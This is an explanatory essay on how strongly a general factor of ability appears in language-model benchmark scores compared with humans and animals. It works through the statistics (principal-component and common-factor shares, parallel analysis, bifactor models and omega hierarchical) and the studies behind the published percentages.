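# Comparing the strength of the general factor in language models, humans and animals

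## Correlated test scores and the general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A person with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than not to be above average at arithmetic and at remembering lists. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*. In samples of people, it typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in test scores (the standard measure of how widely they spread). Researchers have reported similar factors in mice, dogs, deer and orangutans, and since 2023 in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

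The general factor accounts for a considerably larger share of the variation in test scores among language models than among humans. David Ilić first made this comparison in the original version of the paper that became Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), reporting 85 percent for language models and 40 percent for humans. The rewritten paper, which covers 591 models and twelve tests, gives 66 percent for language models. Other researchers have calculated the share of the first principal component, a closely related measure that weights and sums the tests to capture as much of the total variance as possible. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent by that method from 19 models and five tests, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4 percent for a recent set of leading models.

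These numbers may not be comparable with the human ones, because they come from different kinds of tests, which measure with different precision, and from populations that have little in common. Even if they are comparable, it is unclear what a higher percentage would mean. Despite the word "general", a figure of 85 percent does not by itself show breadth, the range of different tasks that one system can do to a given standard.

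### Score matrices and benchmarks

Every study of a general factor starts from a score matrix, a table with one row for each member of the sample (a person, a mouse, a language model) and one column for each test. Each cell holds one member's score on one test. The tests together are called a battery. Krakauer's matrix, for example, has 14 columns and 39 rows for models that companies released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of its cells are empty, because the newer tests did not exist when the early models came out and few people run the old tests on new models. Because of these gaps, the 90 percent figure is based on only the 19 models that had scores on all five tests.

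The tests in the columns are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a set way of marking the answers. The result is usually a percentage correct. HellaSwag, one of the twelve that Ilić and Gignac used, has 10,042 items. Each describes the start of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe an unwilling dog, and the model must pick the most plausible of four continuations. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. In one, a family has 180 children, with boys and girls in the ratio 5 to 7, and the model must work out that each boy gets $52 when the boys share $3,900. Other common benchmarks are MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

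When researchers give a test battery to language models, they put the models in the rows of the score table, where psychologists put people. The arithmetic is the same, but two models may be one network with a little extra training, while two people are plainly separate individuals. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and had 591 left for their main analysis after removing near-duplicates. The models also aren't a sample from a natural population. As Krakauer points out, developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train on overlapping collections of internet text, and know the benchmarks in advance.

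### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation, written *r*, summarizes the relationship between two columns of the matrix as a number between −1 and +1. The calculation first subtracts the test's average from each score and divides the result by the test's standard deviation, the typical distance of scores from the average. It then multiplies each member's two results together and averages the products across members. Members who are above average on both tests, or below average on both, contribute positive products. Members who are above average on one and below average on the other contribute negative products, which lower *r*. If high and low scores on the two tests pair up at random, the products roughly cancel and *r* is close to zero.

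Eight tests form 28 pairs, each with its own correlation. When all or nearly all of these correlations are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Krakauer's definition requires every correlation to be above zero, counting only pairs where at least five models have taken both tests. His eight best-covered benchmarks met this definition, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.96.

Tests can meet this definition even when their correlations are very weak. Krakauer's data also include HumanEval and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), which correlate at 0.04, and that would be enough. The mean inter-test correlation, or r̄, is a better guide to strength. It is the average over all pairs of tests in the battery, and in people it is usually about 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac found an r̄ of 0.73 for language models, and Krakauer's eight benchmarks have an r̄ of 0.82.

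### Spearman's inference

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman first inferred a general factor from a table of positive correlations. His most useful data came from 33 boys at a preparatory school that mainly trained pupils for Harrow. Examinations ranked the boys in Classics, French, English and mathematics. Age alone raised a boy's rank in school, so Spearman took the difference between that rank and his rank in age. He also tested the boys' ear for pitch with a monochord, a single-stringed instrument. They heard 48 pairs of notes, with gaps ranging from 20 vibrations a second down to one, and wrote down which note was higher. The school also ranked the boys in music. Only 22 of them took music lessons, and the pitch and music correlations below come from those 22.

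| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

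All fifteen correlations are positive, and r̄ is 0.61. Spearman found their order even more striking. Classics has the highest correlations with nearly every other measure, followed by French, and the correlations almost always decrease towards the right and bottom of the table. Music correlated more strongly with Classics than with pitch discrimination. A single factor that influenced every subject, but some more than others, would produce this pattern.

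He also tested the idea numerically. If a single common factor explains all the correlations within and between two groups of tests, then the average correlation between the groups, divided by the square root of the product of the average correlations within them, should equal 1. Pitch and music correlate at 0.40, the four school subjects correlate with one another at 0.71 on average, and the average correlation between the two groups is 0.56, so the ratio is 0.56 / √(0.40 × 0.71), or about 1.05. A second method gave 0.96, and he took the true value to be 1. The ratio averaged 1.00 across twelve further pairs of groups.

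To convince doubters of his formula for correcting correlations for measurement error, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. Both were inaccurate, and the bands they hit correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Correcting for this inconsistency raised the correlation between the two shooters to 1.00, the right result because they had aimed at the same sequence. Spearman argued that school examinations and pitch tests were likewise imperfect measures of the same thing, and concluded that the correlations between dissimilar subjects arise from "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

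Spearman's evidence was thin for such a broad conclusion. The sample was only 22 boys, and he could not measure the error in his pitch test, so he had to estimate it for several of his other corrections. At the same school he had also tested the discrimination of light and weight, but he set those results aside because the conditions had been poor. Their correlations with intelligence were only 0.13 and 0.12. Many later studies have confirmed the positive manifold, but there is less support for the idea that it has a single cause. Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 onwards that many small overlapping influences could produce the same correlations. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in a table of scores, from psychological *g*, a capacity that is supposed to cause the regularity. The percentages for people and machines measure psychometric *g*.

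### Loadings and group factors

A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. The table below shows how loadings relate to the correlations between tests, using invented results for several hundred pupils who took tests of vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and geometry.

| Test | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Geometry | Loading on general factor | Loading on group factor |
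|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.4 (verbal) |
| Reading | 0.72 | – | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.4 (verbal) |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 0.49 | – | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.5 (mathematical) |
| Geometry | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.67 | – | 0.6 | 0.5 (mathematical) |

Vocabulary and arithmetic have only the general factor in common, so their correlation is the product of their general loadings, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.72, although the product of their general loadings is also 0.56. The extra 0.16 comes from a group factor, which the two verbal tests share with each other but not with the mathematical tests. Both verbal tests load on it at 0.4, so it adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A mathematical group factor likewise raises the correlation between arithmetic and geometry from 0.42 to 0.67.

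In practice, the analyst sees only the correlations and uses factor analysis to estimate the loadings from them. A test's loading depends on the other tests in the battery. Adding four more verbal tests to this battery would shift the dimension that best summarises it towards verbal skill.

Spearman found a group factor in his own data. Two Latin exercises correlated at 0.66, two French exercises at 0.71, and the Latin with the French at 0.59. His ratio was therefore 0.86 rather than 1, and he estimated that about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair. He thought group factors arose only between very similar subjects, but later researchers found them widely. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* recounts how human abilities came to be usually described as a hierarchy. Single tests are at the bottom, and above them are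 group factors such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). Because the group factors also correlate with one another, a general factor sits at the top.

Language-model scores have some of this structure, though less than one might expect. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories, so a model's rank in one field predicts its rank in other fields nearly as well as in the same field. Ilić and Gignac chose their twelve tests to represent four group factors but found evidence of only one, which combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component dominates. A second, barely distinguishable from chance, separates models that are good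 at agentic tasks (multi-step jobs that a model carries out by itself) but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile.

### Differences within a sample

None of these quantities measures an amount of intelligence. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting the average score on each test, which removes any information about how well the sample performed overall. If every model in a study gained ten percentage points on every benchmark, the correlations, the loadings and the general factor would not change.

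Human test scores have risen without the general factor getting stronger. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter et al., 2024) compared samples of Austrians who took the same intelligence test in 2005, 2011 and 2018, 1,392 people in all. Between 2005 and 2018, scores rose in every part of the test, by about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations. The paper's index of the general factor's strength fell from 0.908 to 0.892, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

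A sample of models can therefore show a strong general factor without being capable, and the reverse is also possible. If the scores of ten poor models rise and fall together across every benchmark, the general factor will account for nearly all the variance, although none of the models can do much. Ten excellent models, each with a different slight weakness, might show no general factor. Much confusion comes from the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which computer scientists generally use for a level of ability, often the human level. Ilić and Gignac use "general" in the psychologists' sense, where it refers to correlations that appear among weak and strong performers alike, and they chose the more cautious label "artificial general ability" for what they found.

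The general factor also depends on which individuals or models are compared. Among 36 village children, Spearman found that better pitch discrimination at first seemed to go with lower intelligence, with a correlation of −0.25. The two measures were related to age in opposite directions, and when he corrected for age and measurement error, the correlation became +0.41. He drew few other conclusions from such a small, noisy data set, but the same problem can arise in any sample that mixes old and young, or early and late models.

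Psychologists often go further and use differences between people to draw conclusions about how one person's mind works. According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used adult intelligence test, the theory of general intelligence treats *g* as something within each person that is responsible for their performance. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) checked whether task scores correlate in the same way within a person as they do between people. They had 101 young adults do nine tasks of memory and mental speed on about 100 days each, then calculated the correlations between people, as is usual, and within each person across days.

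The general factor was much less prominent within people across days than between people. On a measure of how evenly all nine tasks share one dimension, with a maximum of 3, the comparison between people scored 2.93 and the comparison across days scored 2.08. Removing the slow improvement from practice lowered the second figure to 1.06. After this adjustment, the correlations between people predicted an individual's daily variation no better than that individual's own average did for almost all the tasks. A factor from a comparison of 591 language models likewise describes how the models differ from one another. Showing how the skills of any one model depend on each other requires other evidence.

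## How the share of variance is calculated

The percentage of variance attributed to the general factor depends on the correlations among the tests, which statistic the researcher calculates, how many tests the battery has and how many individuals took them. The calculation is easiest to follow when every pair of tests has the same correlation, r̄.

### The principal-component share

Analysts first standardise each test to a variance of 1, so a battery of *p* tests has a total variance of *p*. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that has the largest variance possible when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Its variance is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. This matrix is the table of correlations between the tests, with 1s on the diagonal because each test correlates perfectly with itself.

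If all the correlations are equal and positive, no test deserves more weight than any other, so each gets a weight of 1/√*p*. The variance of a plain sum of the tests is the total of all the entries in the matrix, which has *p* ones and *p*(*p* − 1) correlations of r̄. Weights of 1/√*p* divide this variance by *p*, so:

first eigenvalue = [*p* + *p*(*p* − 1)r̄] / *p* = 1 + (*p* − 1)r̄

Dividing again by the total variance, *p*, gives the share:

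principal-component share = r̄ + (1 − r̄)/*p*

The second term, (1 − r̄)/*p*, comes from variance specific to each test, including measurement error. A weighted sum of tests contains some of this variance. The separate parts mostly cancel out in a large battery, but they can make up much of the result in a small one.

If the tests are uncorrelated, r̄ is zero and the share is 1/*p*. The first component then accounts for 25 percent of the variance with four tests and 20 percent with five. No battery can have a share below 1/*p*, because the *p* components have a total variance of *p*, so their average variance is 1 and the largest must be at least 1.

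### The common-factor share

Factor analysis splits each test score into a part that depends on the common factor and a part unrelated to the other tests, and it leaves the second part out of the factor's share of variance. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the factor, so if every correlation is r̄, every loading is √r̄. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so the common-factor share is r̄, however many tests there are.

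With real data, one common method replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the matrix with estimates of how much variance each test shares with the rest. *Constructs, Components, and Factor Models* (Revelle, 2012) calls the result a reduced matrix. The analyst then extracts eigenvalues from it, as in principal components analysis.

The table compares the two statistics at three levels of correlation. The lowest, 0.185, is an average for animals from *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020). The middle value is typical of people, and the highest is the one Ilić and Gignac found for language models.

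| r̄ | Common-factor share | Component share, 4 tests | Component share, 5 tests | Component share, 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | 18.5% | 39% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.475 | 47.5% | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| 0.73 | 73% | 80% | 78% | 75% |

The choice of statistic matters most when correlations are weak. With four tests, switching from the common factor to the principal component more than doubles the share of variance for animals but raises it by only a tenth for language models. The language-model share is therefore four times the animal share with the common factor but twice the animal share with the principal component, although the correlations are the same.

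Published figures sometimes mix the common-factor share with the component share. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) gave nine tasks to 31 pheasant chicks. They chose factor analysis because it uses only the variance that tasks share, and they report that the first factor explained 35.5 percent of the variance in one set of six tasks. But the squared loadings they list for that set average only 24 percent, which is the common-factor share. The 35.5 percent appears to be the component share of the same data.

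### Unequal correlations and the pheasant study

In real batteries some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others. An equally weighted sum still has a variance of 1 + (*p* − 1)r̄, where r̄ is now the average correlation. But the first component has the largest variance of any weighting, so its eigenvalue must be at least this large and is usually larger. A reported component share therefore gives only an upper limit on the average correlation:

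r̄ ≤ (*p* × share − 1) / (*p* − 1)

The limit is close to the true value when the correlations are similar. Krakauer calculated both r̄ and the component share for four benchmarks in successive periods. Among models from March 2023 to March 2024, r̄ was 0.90 and the share was 92 percent, close to the 92.5 percent predicted by the equal-correlation formula. The formula also matches his figures for two other periods to within a percentage point. In the last period, which has only four models, r̄ was 0.43 and the share was 64 percent, but the formula predicts 57 percent. Converting the 64 percent share back to a correlation would therefore give 0.52, which is too high.

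The error can be much larger when some correlations are negative. Langley, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, tested more than 450 young pheasants on four tasks. In a test of inhibitory control, the birds had to reach around a transparent barrier for food without pecking at it. The other tasks were to learn which of two colours marked a food well, to learn that the farther of two identical wells held food, and to find the one rewarded well among ten covered ones. The researchers scored every task so that higher numbers meant better performance, and estimated these correlations:

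| | Colour | Near or far well | Ten wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | −0.168 | 0.089 | 0.147 |
| Colour | – | 0.012 | −0.162 |
| Near or far well | – | – | 0.244 |

The six correlations average 0.027, so on the whole, birds that are good at one task are only slightly more likely to be good at another. If all six correlations were 0.027, the first component would account for 27 percent of the variance. It actually accounted for 35 percent, which is within the range that researchers have reported as evidence of a general factor in other animals.

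The component accounts for 35 percent of the variance because colour learning loads on it with the opposite sign from the other three tasks. Reversing the colour scores, so that a poor learner scores high, changes the sign of three correlations and raises the average correlation to 0.133. Four tests with that average give a share of 35 percent, so the upper limit from the conversion formula is also 0.133, five times the real average. The component is not a general factor, which has to load positively on every test. Langley and colleagues concluded that the birds' performance did not support a general factor.

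They also used a family tree of the birds to estimate genetic correlations, which measure how far the same inherited differences affect performance on two tasks. This time the first component accounted for 69 percent of the variance, and all four tasks loaded in the same direction. But this is weak evidence for a genetic general factor, because the estimates were extremely uncertain. None of the six genetic correlations was statistically significant, and two were at the maximum possible value of 1.

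### Small samples and parallel analysis

Sampling error in the correlations tends to raise the component share, even when the errors are as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose that 20 animals take five completely unrelated tests. The ten sample correlations will have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a few will probably be above 0.25 or below −0.25. The positive and negative errors largely cancel in the average, r̄, which will usually be within 0.15 of zero. But the analysis chooses the first component's weights to fit the sample, and by giving a test a negative weight it can make chance negative correlations raise the share too. On average the first component will account for about a third of the variance, although the true figure is 20 percent.

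Björklund (2019), in *Be careful with your principal components*, makes the same point about the whole series of components. In any sample, the eigenvalues run from larger to smaller, even if the tests have no structure. This makes the Kaiser criterion, a popular rule of thumb that accepts any component with an eigenvalue above 1, unreliable. The average eigenvalue is 1, so the first exceeds 1 in practically every data set.

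Parallel analysis is a better check. The analyst generates many random data sets with the same number of individuals and tests as the real data, and calculates the first eigenvalue of each. A component counts as real only if its eigenvalue is larger than the average random eigenvalue or, more strictly, the 95th percentile, which only one random data set in twenty exceeds. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes the original version, in which the random numbers come from a normal distribution. Many researchers now shuffle each column of the real score matrix instead, which keeps each test's spread of scores but breaks the link between an individual's scores on different tests.

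Krakauer used the strict cut-off with 10,000 shuffles. His main analysis, with 19 models and five tests, is almost the same size as the example of 20 animals. The table gives his eigenvalues as percentages of the total variance.

| Sample | Tests | 95th percentile of shuffled data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 models | 4 | 45% | 93% |
| 19 models | 5 | 41% | 90% |
| 9 models | 6 | 49% | 62% |
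| 7 models (April to September 2024) | 5 | 58% | 77% |

All four results pass, so chance alone does not explain the general factor in language models. An animal study with 20 subjects and five tests would need a component share of roughly 40 percent to pass. A true r̄ of 0.185 corresponds to only 35 percent, so a study of that size could easily miss a real but weak general factor. Larger samples solve this problem. *PCAtest* (Camargo, 2022) detected a correlation of 0.25 every time in simulations with 100 individuals and five tests.

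Small samples inflate the share of variance much more for weak general factors than for strong ones, since a share that is already 90 percent cannot rise much further. This bias makes the gap in general factor strength between animals and language models look smaller than it is. Many researchers do not check for this bias. Camargo reviewed 155 articles from 2021, mostly in the life sciences, that used principal components, and none had tested whether the analysis as a whole differed from chance.

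Parallel analysis can also mislead when researchers try several batteries. Van Horik and colleagues tested 31 chicks on nine tasks, and the factor they extracted failed parallel analysis because its eigenvalue was 1.6, below the cut-off of 1.76. They then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 passed. Anyone who had run just one of those 14 sets could have reported a significant first factor. Yet in most of those 14 sets, birds that did well on motor tasks and on relearning a colour rule did worse at reaching around a barrier.

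### Bifactor models and omega hierarchical

If a set of tests passes parallel analysis, some of the tests are related, but a single general factor may still describe them badly. Parallel analysis suggested one dimension for the twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac gave to language models, but the one-factor model they fitted reproduced the correlations between the tests poorly. They note that parallel analysis gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases.

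In a bifactor model, each test can load on the general factor and also on a group factor. The two kinds of factor are uncorrelated, so the model can divide each test's variance between them. It assigns variance that only some of the tests share to the group factors, so the general factor's share is usually lower than in a model without them.

The invented tests of vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and geometry show how much difference this makes. Their general loadings were 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, and their group loadings were 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The squared general loadings add up to 1.98 and the squared group loadings to 0.82, out of a total variance of 4. The average correlation between the tests is 0.56.

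| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-component share | 2.67 / 4 | 67% |
| Common-factor share, one factor only | about r̄ | 56% |
| General-factor share, bifactor model | 1.98 / 4 | 50% |
| Explained common variance | 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.82) | 71% |
| Omega hierarchical | 2.8² / 10.68 | 0.73 |

All five results describe the same six correlations. *A Measurement Invariance Analysis of the Anxiety Scale for Autism–Adults* uses explained common variance to judge whether a questionnaire measures one thing. This figure is high because it ignores variance specific to single tests. Comparing the 71 percent with a 50 percent share from another study would be a mistake.

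Omega hierarchical is the proportion of variance in a total score that is due to the general factor. To calculate it, the analyst adds the general loadings (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.8), squares the sum, and divides by the variance of the total score. That variance is the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix, here 10.68, so omega hierarchical is 0.73. Omega total also counts the group factors, and for these tests it is 0.89. The difference between the two statistics can be large. *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire* reports an omega total of 0.915 but an omega hierarchical of only 0.548, so group factors account for much of the reliable variance in its total score.

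*Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* gives 0.50 as the minimum acceptable omega hierarchical, and 0.75 as a better standard, for total scores on the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of intelligence tests. These standards are easier to meet with a long battery, because adding up more tests accumulates the general factor's contributions while the parts unique to each test partly cancel. Twelve tests with a correlation of only 0.185 and no group factors would have an omega hierarchical of 0.73, the same as the four invented tests, whose average correlation is three times as high. Omega hierarchical measures how well a total score reflects the general factor, and is a poor measure of how strongly individual tests correlate.

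Ilić and Gignac's figure of 66 percent for language models is the general factor's share of the variance in a bifactor model. The squared loadings on the general factor add up to 7.87, and dividing by the twelve tests gives 65.6 percent. In the same data, a single common factor would account for about 73 percent of the variance, and the first principal component for about 76 percent. The choice of statistic is therefore responsible for about ten points of the difference between their 66 percent and Krakauer's 90 percent.

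They also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94, compared with values in the mid to high 0.80s for people. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Their squared loadings add up to 7.87, and their average correlation (r̄) is 0.73. With these values, the formula gives at most 0.87 for a total score that weights the twelve standardised tests equally. This is within the human range, so omega hierarchical does not clearly show a stronger general factor in language models, although r̄ does.

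### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same statistic for each population. It compares one principal-component share with another, and a bifactor share with one from a model that also separates group factors. If a study reports only one kind of share but prints its correlation matrix, other researchers can calculate the other kinds from the matrix.

Each component share should also be reported with the number of tests, because the same share can reflect weaker correlations when there are fewer tests. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* reports that the first component of four tasks accounted for 41.38 percent of the variance in wild Australian magpies. The paper notes that the eigenvalue was above 1 and describes the share as similar to the general factor in many species, including 40 percent in humans. But a component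 share of 41.38 percent from four tasks means that the average correlation was at most 0.22, while a human common-factor share of 40 percent implies an average of about 0.40. Even if the human figure were a component share from twelve tests, the average could be as high as 0.35. None of the correlations between the magpies' three physical tasks was statistically significant.

The most useful addition is r̄, calculated from the original scores with their signs intact. If *p* tests are unrelated, r̄ is zero, whereas the component share is 1/*p*. Chance errors tend to cancel out in r̄, and a negative correlation lowers it. Studies should also give the sample size, the result of a parallel analysis and the reliability of each test, because measurement error lowers r̄. If every population took twelve tests, the average correlations of 0.185 for animals, 0.475 for people and 0.73 for language models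 would correspond to component shares of 25, 52 and 75 percent.

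## The general factor in people

The human figure of 40 to 50 percent summarises many studies that used different tests and statistics. Ilić and Gignac took it from Deary, Johnson and Houlihan's *Genetic foundations of human intelligence* (2009). That review relies on the American psychologist John Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of more than 400 data sets from the twentieth century. Deary and colleagues give 40 to 50 percent "or even more", and do not say whether they mean the common-factor share or the principal-component share.

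The average correlations between tests suggest that the range refers to the common-factor share. Ilić and Gignac took the usual average correlation (r̄) of 0.45 to 0.50 from Detterman and Daniel (1989) and Walker and colleagues (2023). This implies a common-factor share of about 45 to 50 percent, which fits the range. The component share for twelve tests would be 50 to 54 percent, which is too high. But some researchers quote a similar number for the component share. Fawns-Ritchie and Deary (2020), in *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests*, write that the first principal component typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in a wide range of tests.

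### A worked example from the Wechsler scales

Deary and colleagues also describe an ordinary data set in enough detail to remove the ambiguity. In it, more than 2,000 American children and adolescents took ten tests from the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-IV). The analysis divides the variance of each test between the general factor, four group factors (verbal comprehension, nonverbal reasoning, working memory and processing speed) and a remainder unique to that test. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

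| | General factor | Group factors | Unique to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (explaining what words mean) | 50% | 20% | 31% |
| Block Design (copying patterns with coloured cubes) | 42% | 8% | 49% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38% | 16% | 46% |

The general factor's average share in people, 38 percent, is below the usual range of 40 to 50 percent because it leaves out the group factors. Ilić and Gignac's 66 percent for language models also leaves out group factors, although their model has only one. It is therefore better to compare the 66 percent with 38 percent than with the usual range, and this comparison makes the gap between people and language models wider.

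The same data give an approximate omega hierarchical. The ten general loadings average 0.62, so the general factor contributes about 6.2², or 38.4, to the variance of the total score. The group factors contribute about 4 and the unique parts 4.6, for a total of about 47. Omega hierarchical is then 38.4 / 47, or about 0.82, slightly below the mid to high 0.80s that Ilić and Gignac cite for people. A total variance of 47 also implies an average correlation of about 0.41 between the ten tests.

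### Average correlations across 122 batteries

A much larger collection of data points to a similar value. Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, gathered 47,231 correlations from 552 correlation matrices in the technical manuals of 122 published test batteries. They studied which mental abilities predict skill in mathematics, but they also report how the abilities correlate with one another. Every pair had a positive average correlation.

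One of their analyses covers twelve narrow abilities, such as vocabulary, deductive reasoning and memory for things heard, along with five mathematical skills. The 66 pairs among the twelve abilities have an average correlation of 0.40, which corresponds to a common-factor share of about 40 percent and a component share of about 45 percent. The table groups the abilities by type, and its diagonal gives the average correlation between different abilities of the same type.

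| | Knowledge and language | Reasoning | Working memory | Visual processing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Working memory | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Visual processing | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The human figure depends heavily on which of these abilities a battery covers. Tests of visual processing and working memory have the weakest correlations, so a battery that leaves them out has a stronger general factor. The abilities in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics correlate at 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for the original twelve. Ilić and Gignac chose their language-model tests from roughly these areas and included no spatial tests. They note that even the similar verbal tests in the Wechsler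 scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, whereas their language-model tests correlate at 0.73.

Speed tests also weaken the general factor. Researchers gave a sample of Scottish people the eleven tests of the WAIS-R, an earlier Wechsler scale for adults. The average correlation between tests (r̄) was 0.42. Vocabulary correlated with the other ten tests at 0.51 on average, but Digit Symbol, in which people copy symbols against the clock, averaged only 0.29. Without Digit Symbol, r̄ rises to 0.45. Squaring and averaging the published loadings for all eleven tests gives a 48 percent share of the variance, about what the first principal component should account for when r̄ is 0.42. A share near the top of the usual range can therefore come from an average correlation below 0.45.

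The average of 0.40 from Niileksela and colleagues may be slightly low for batteries in everyday use, because they included only tests that mainly measure one ability. For example, they excluded a test in which people repeat made-up words, because it requires both careful listening and short-term memory. Tests that draw on several abilities share more with the rest of a battery, so they probably correlate with it more strongly. But the WISC-IV and WAIS-R data, which were not filtered this way, give only 0.41 and 0.42, so a value just above 0.40 is better supported for a broad battery than 0.45 to 0.50.

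Individual batteries can still differ widely from the average. The correlation between a given pair of abilities typically varied by about 0.1 between samples, even after allowing for chance. Niileksela and colleagues did not test whether age, test publisher or publication date explained the variation.

### Representative samples and age norms

The strength of the general factor also depends on who takes the tests. *The g Factor* (Jensen, 1998) makes this point by comparing the group tested with a large random sample of the general population. University students, for instance, include few weak performers, so they differ less in general ability than the whole population does. The differences specific to each test remain, so the correlations between tests fall. Combining students with people who have severe learning difficulties widens the spread in general ability and raises the correlations.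 To avoid both distortions, publishers of the main batteries try to match their samples to census data, and Niileksela and colleagues excluded samples of patients.

Age can have an even larger effect, especially in children. A typical 15-year-old knows more words than a typical 6-year-old, solves harder puzzles and remembers longer lists. In a sample that includes both ages, raw scores on vocabulary, puzzle and memory tests will correlate strongly even if the abilities are unrelated among children of the same age. Psychologists therefore convert raw scores to age-adjusted scores, which show how far each child is above or below the average for their age.

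A simple formula shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that age accounts for a fraction *a* of the variance on each of two tests and raises the average score on both in step. If children of the same age have a correlation of *r*, the correlation in the mixed sample is:

mixed-age correlation = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

If the correlation between two abilities at any given age, *r*, is 0.40 and age accounts for half the variance, the mixed-age correlation is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70. That is close to the 0.73 for language models, although *r* is no higher than usual. Even if *r* were zero, the mixed-age correlation would be 0.50.

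Vocabulary stays fairly stable between ages 40 and 80, while reasoning, memory and speed tend to decline. Mixing those ages in one sample strengthens the correlations among the declining abilities but may weaken their correlations with vocabulary. Scoring people against age norms removes both effects.

The published human figures mostly exclude age differences. Wechsler scores are normed by age, and when a test manual gave correlations for both the full sample and separate ages or school grades, Niileksela and colleagues used the separate ones. All their data come from English-speaking people in the United States.

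### Evidence from other countries

A general factor also appears in countries with very different schools and cultures. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) reanalysed 97 samples with 52,340 people. A single factor emerged in 71 samples. Another 23 had several factors, but the correlations among these produced a single general factor. Warne told his university, Utah Valley University, that he and Burningham had deliberately looked for samples in which a general factor would be least likely to appear if it were specific to Western culture.

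The first factor accounted for 45.9 percent of the variance on average, which is close to the usual figure for Western samples. But the standard deviation was 12.9 percentage points, so shares of 33 or 59 percent were not unusual. Warne gives the highest share as 86.3 percent in his notes on the paper, posted on the annotation website Hypothesis. A human sample can therefore have a higher share than the language models' 66 percent. The original researchers used many different tasks, both conventional and unconventional, so the variation cannot be attributed to nationality. The study is strong evidence that the general factor is widespread, but not that it is equally strong everywhere.

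*A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports results from 217 adults in Ecuador who took eleven tests. All 55 correlations between the tests were positive and large, and factor analysis yielded one general factor.

### Agreement between batteries

A single human percentage would mean little if each battery produced its own general factor. In two studies, from 2004 and 2008, Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared general factors from several batteries that the same people had taken. Most of the factors correlated at 0.95 to 1.00. The exception was the factor from a test containing only matrix puzzles, in which people identify the missing piece of a pattern. It correlated with the others at 0.79 to 0.96. Deary and colleagues conclude that batteries with reasonably varied tests rank people in almost the same order.

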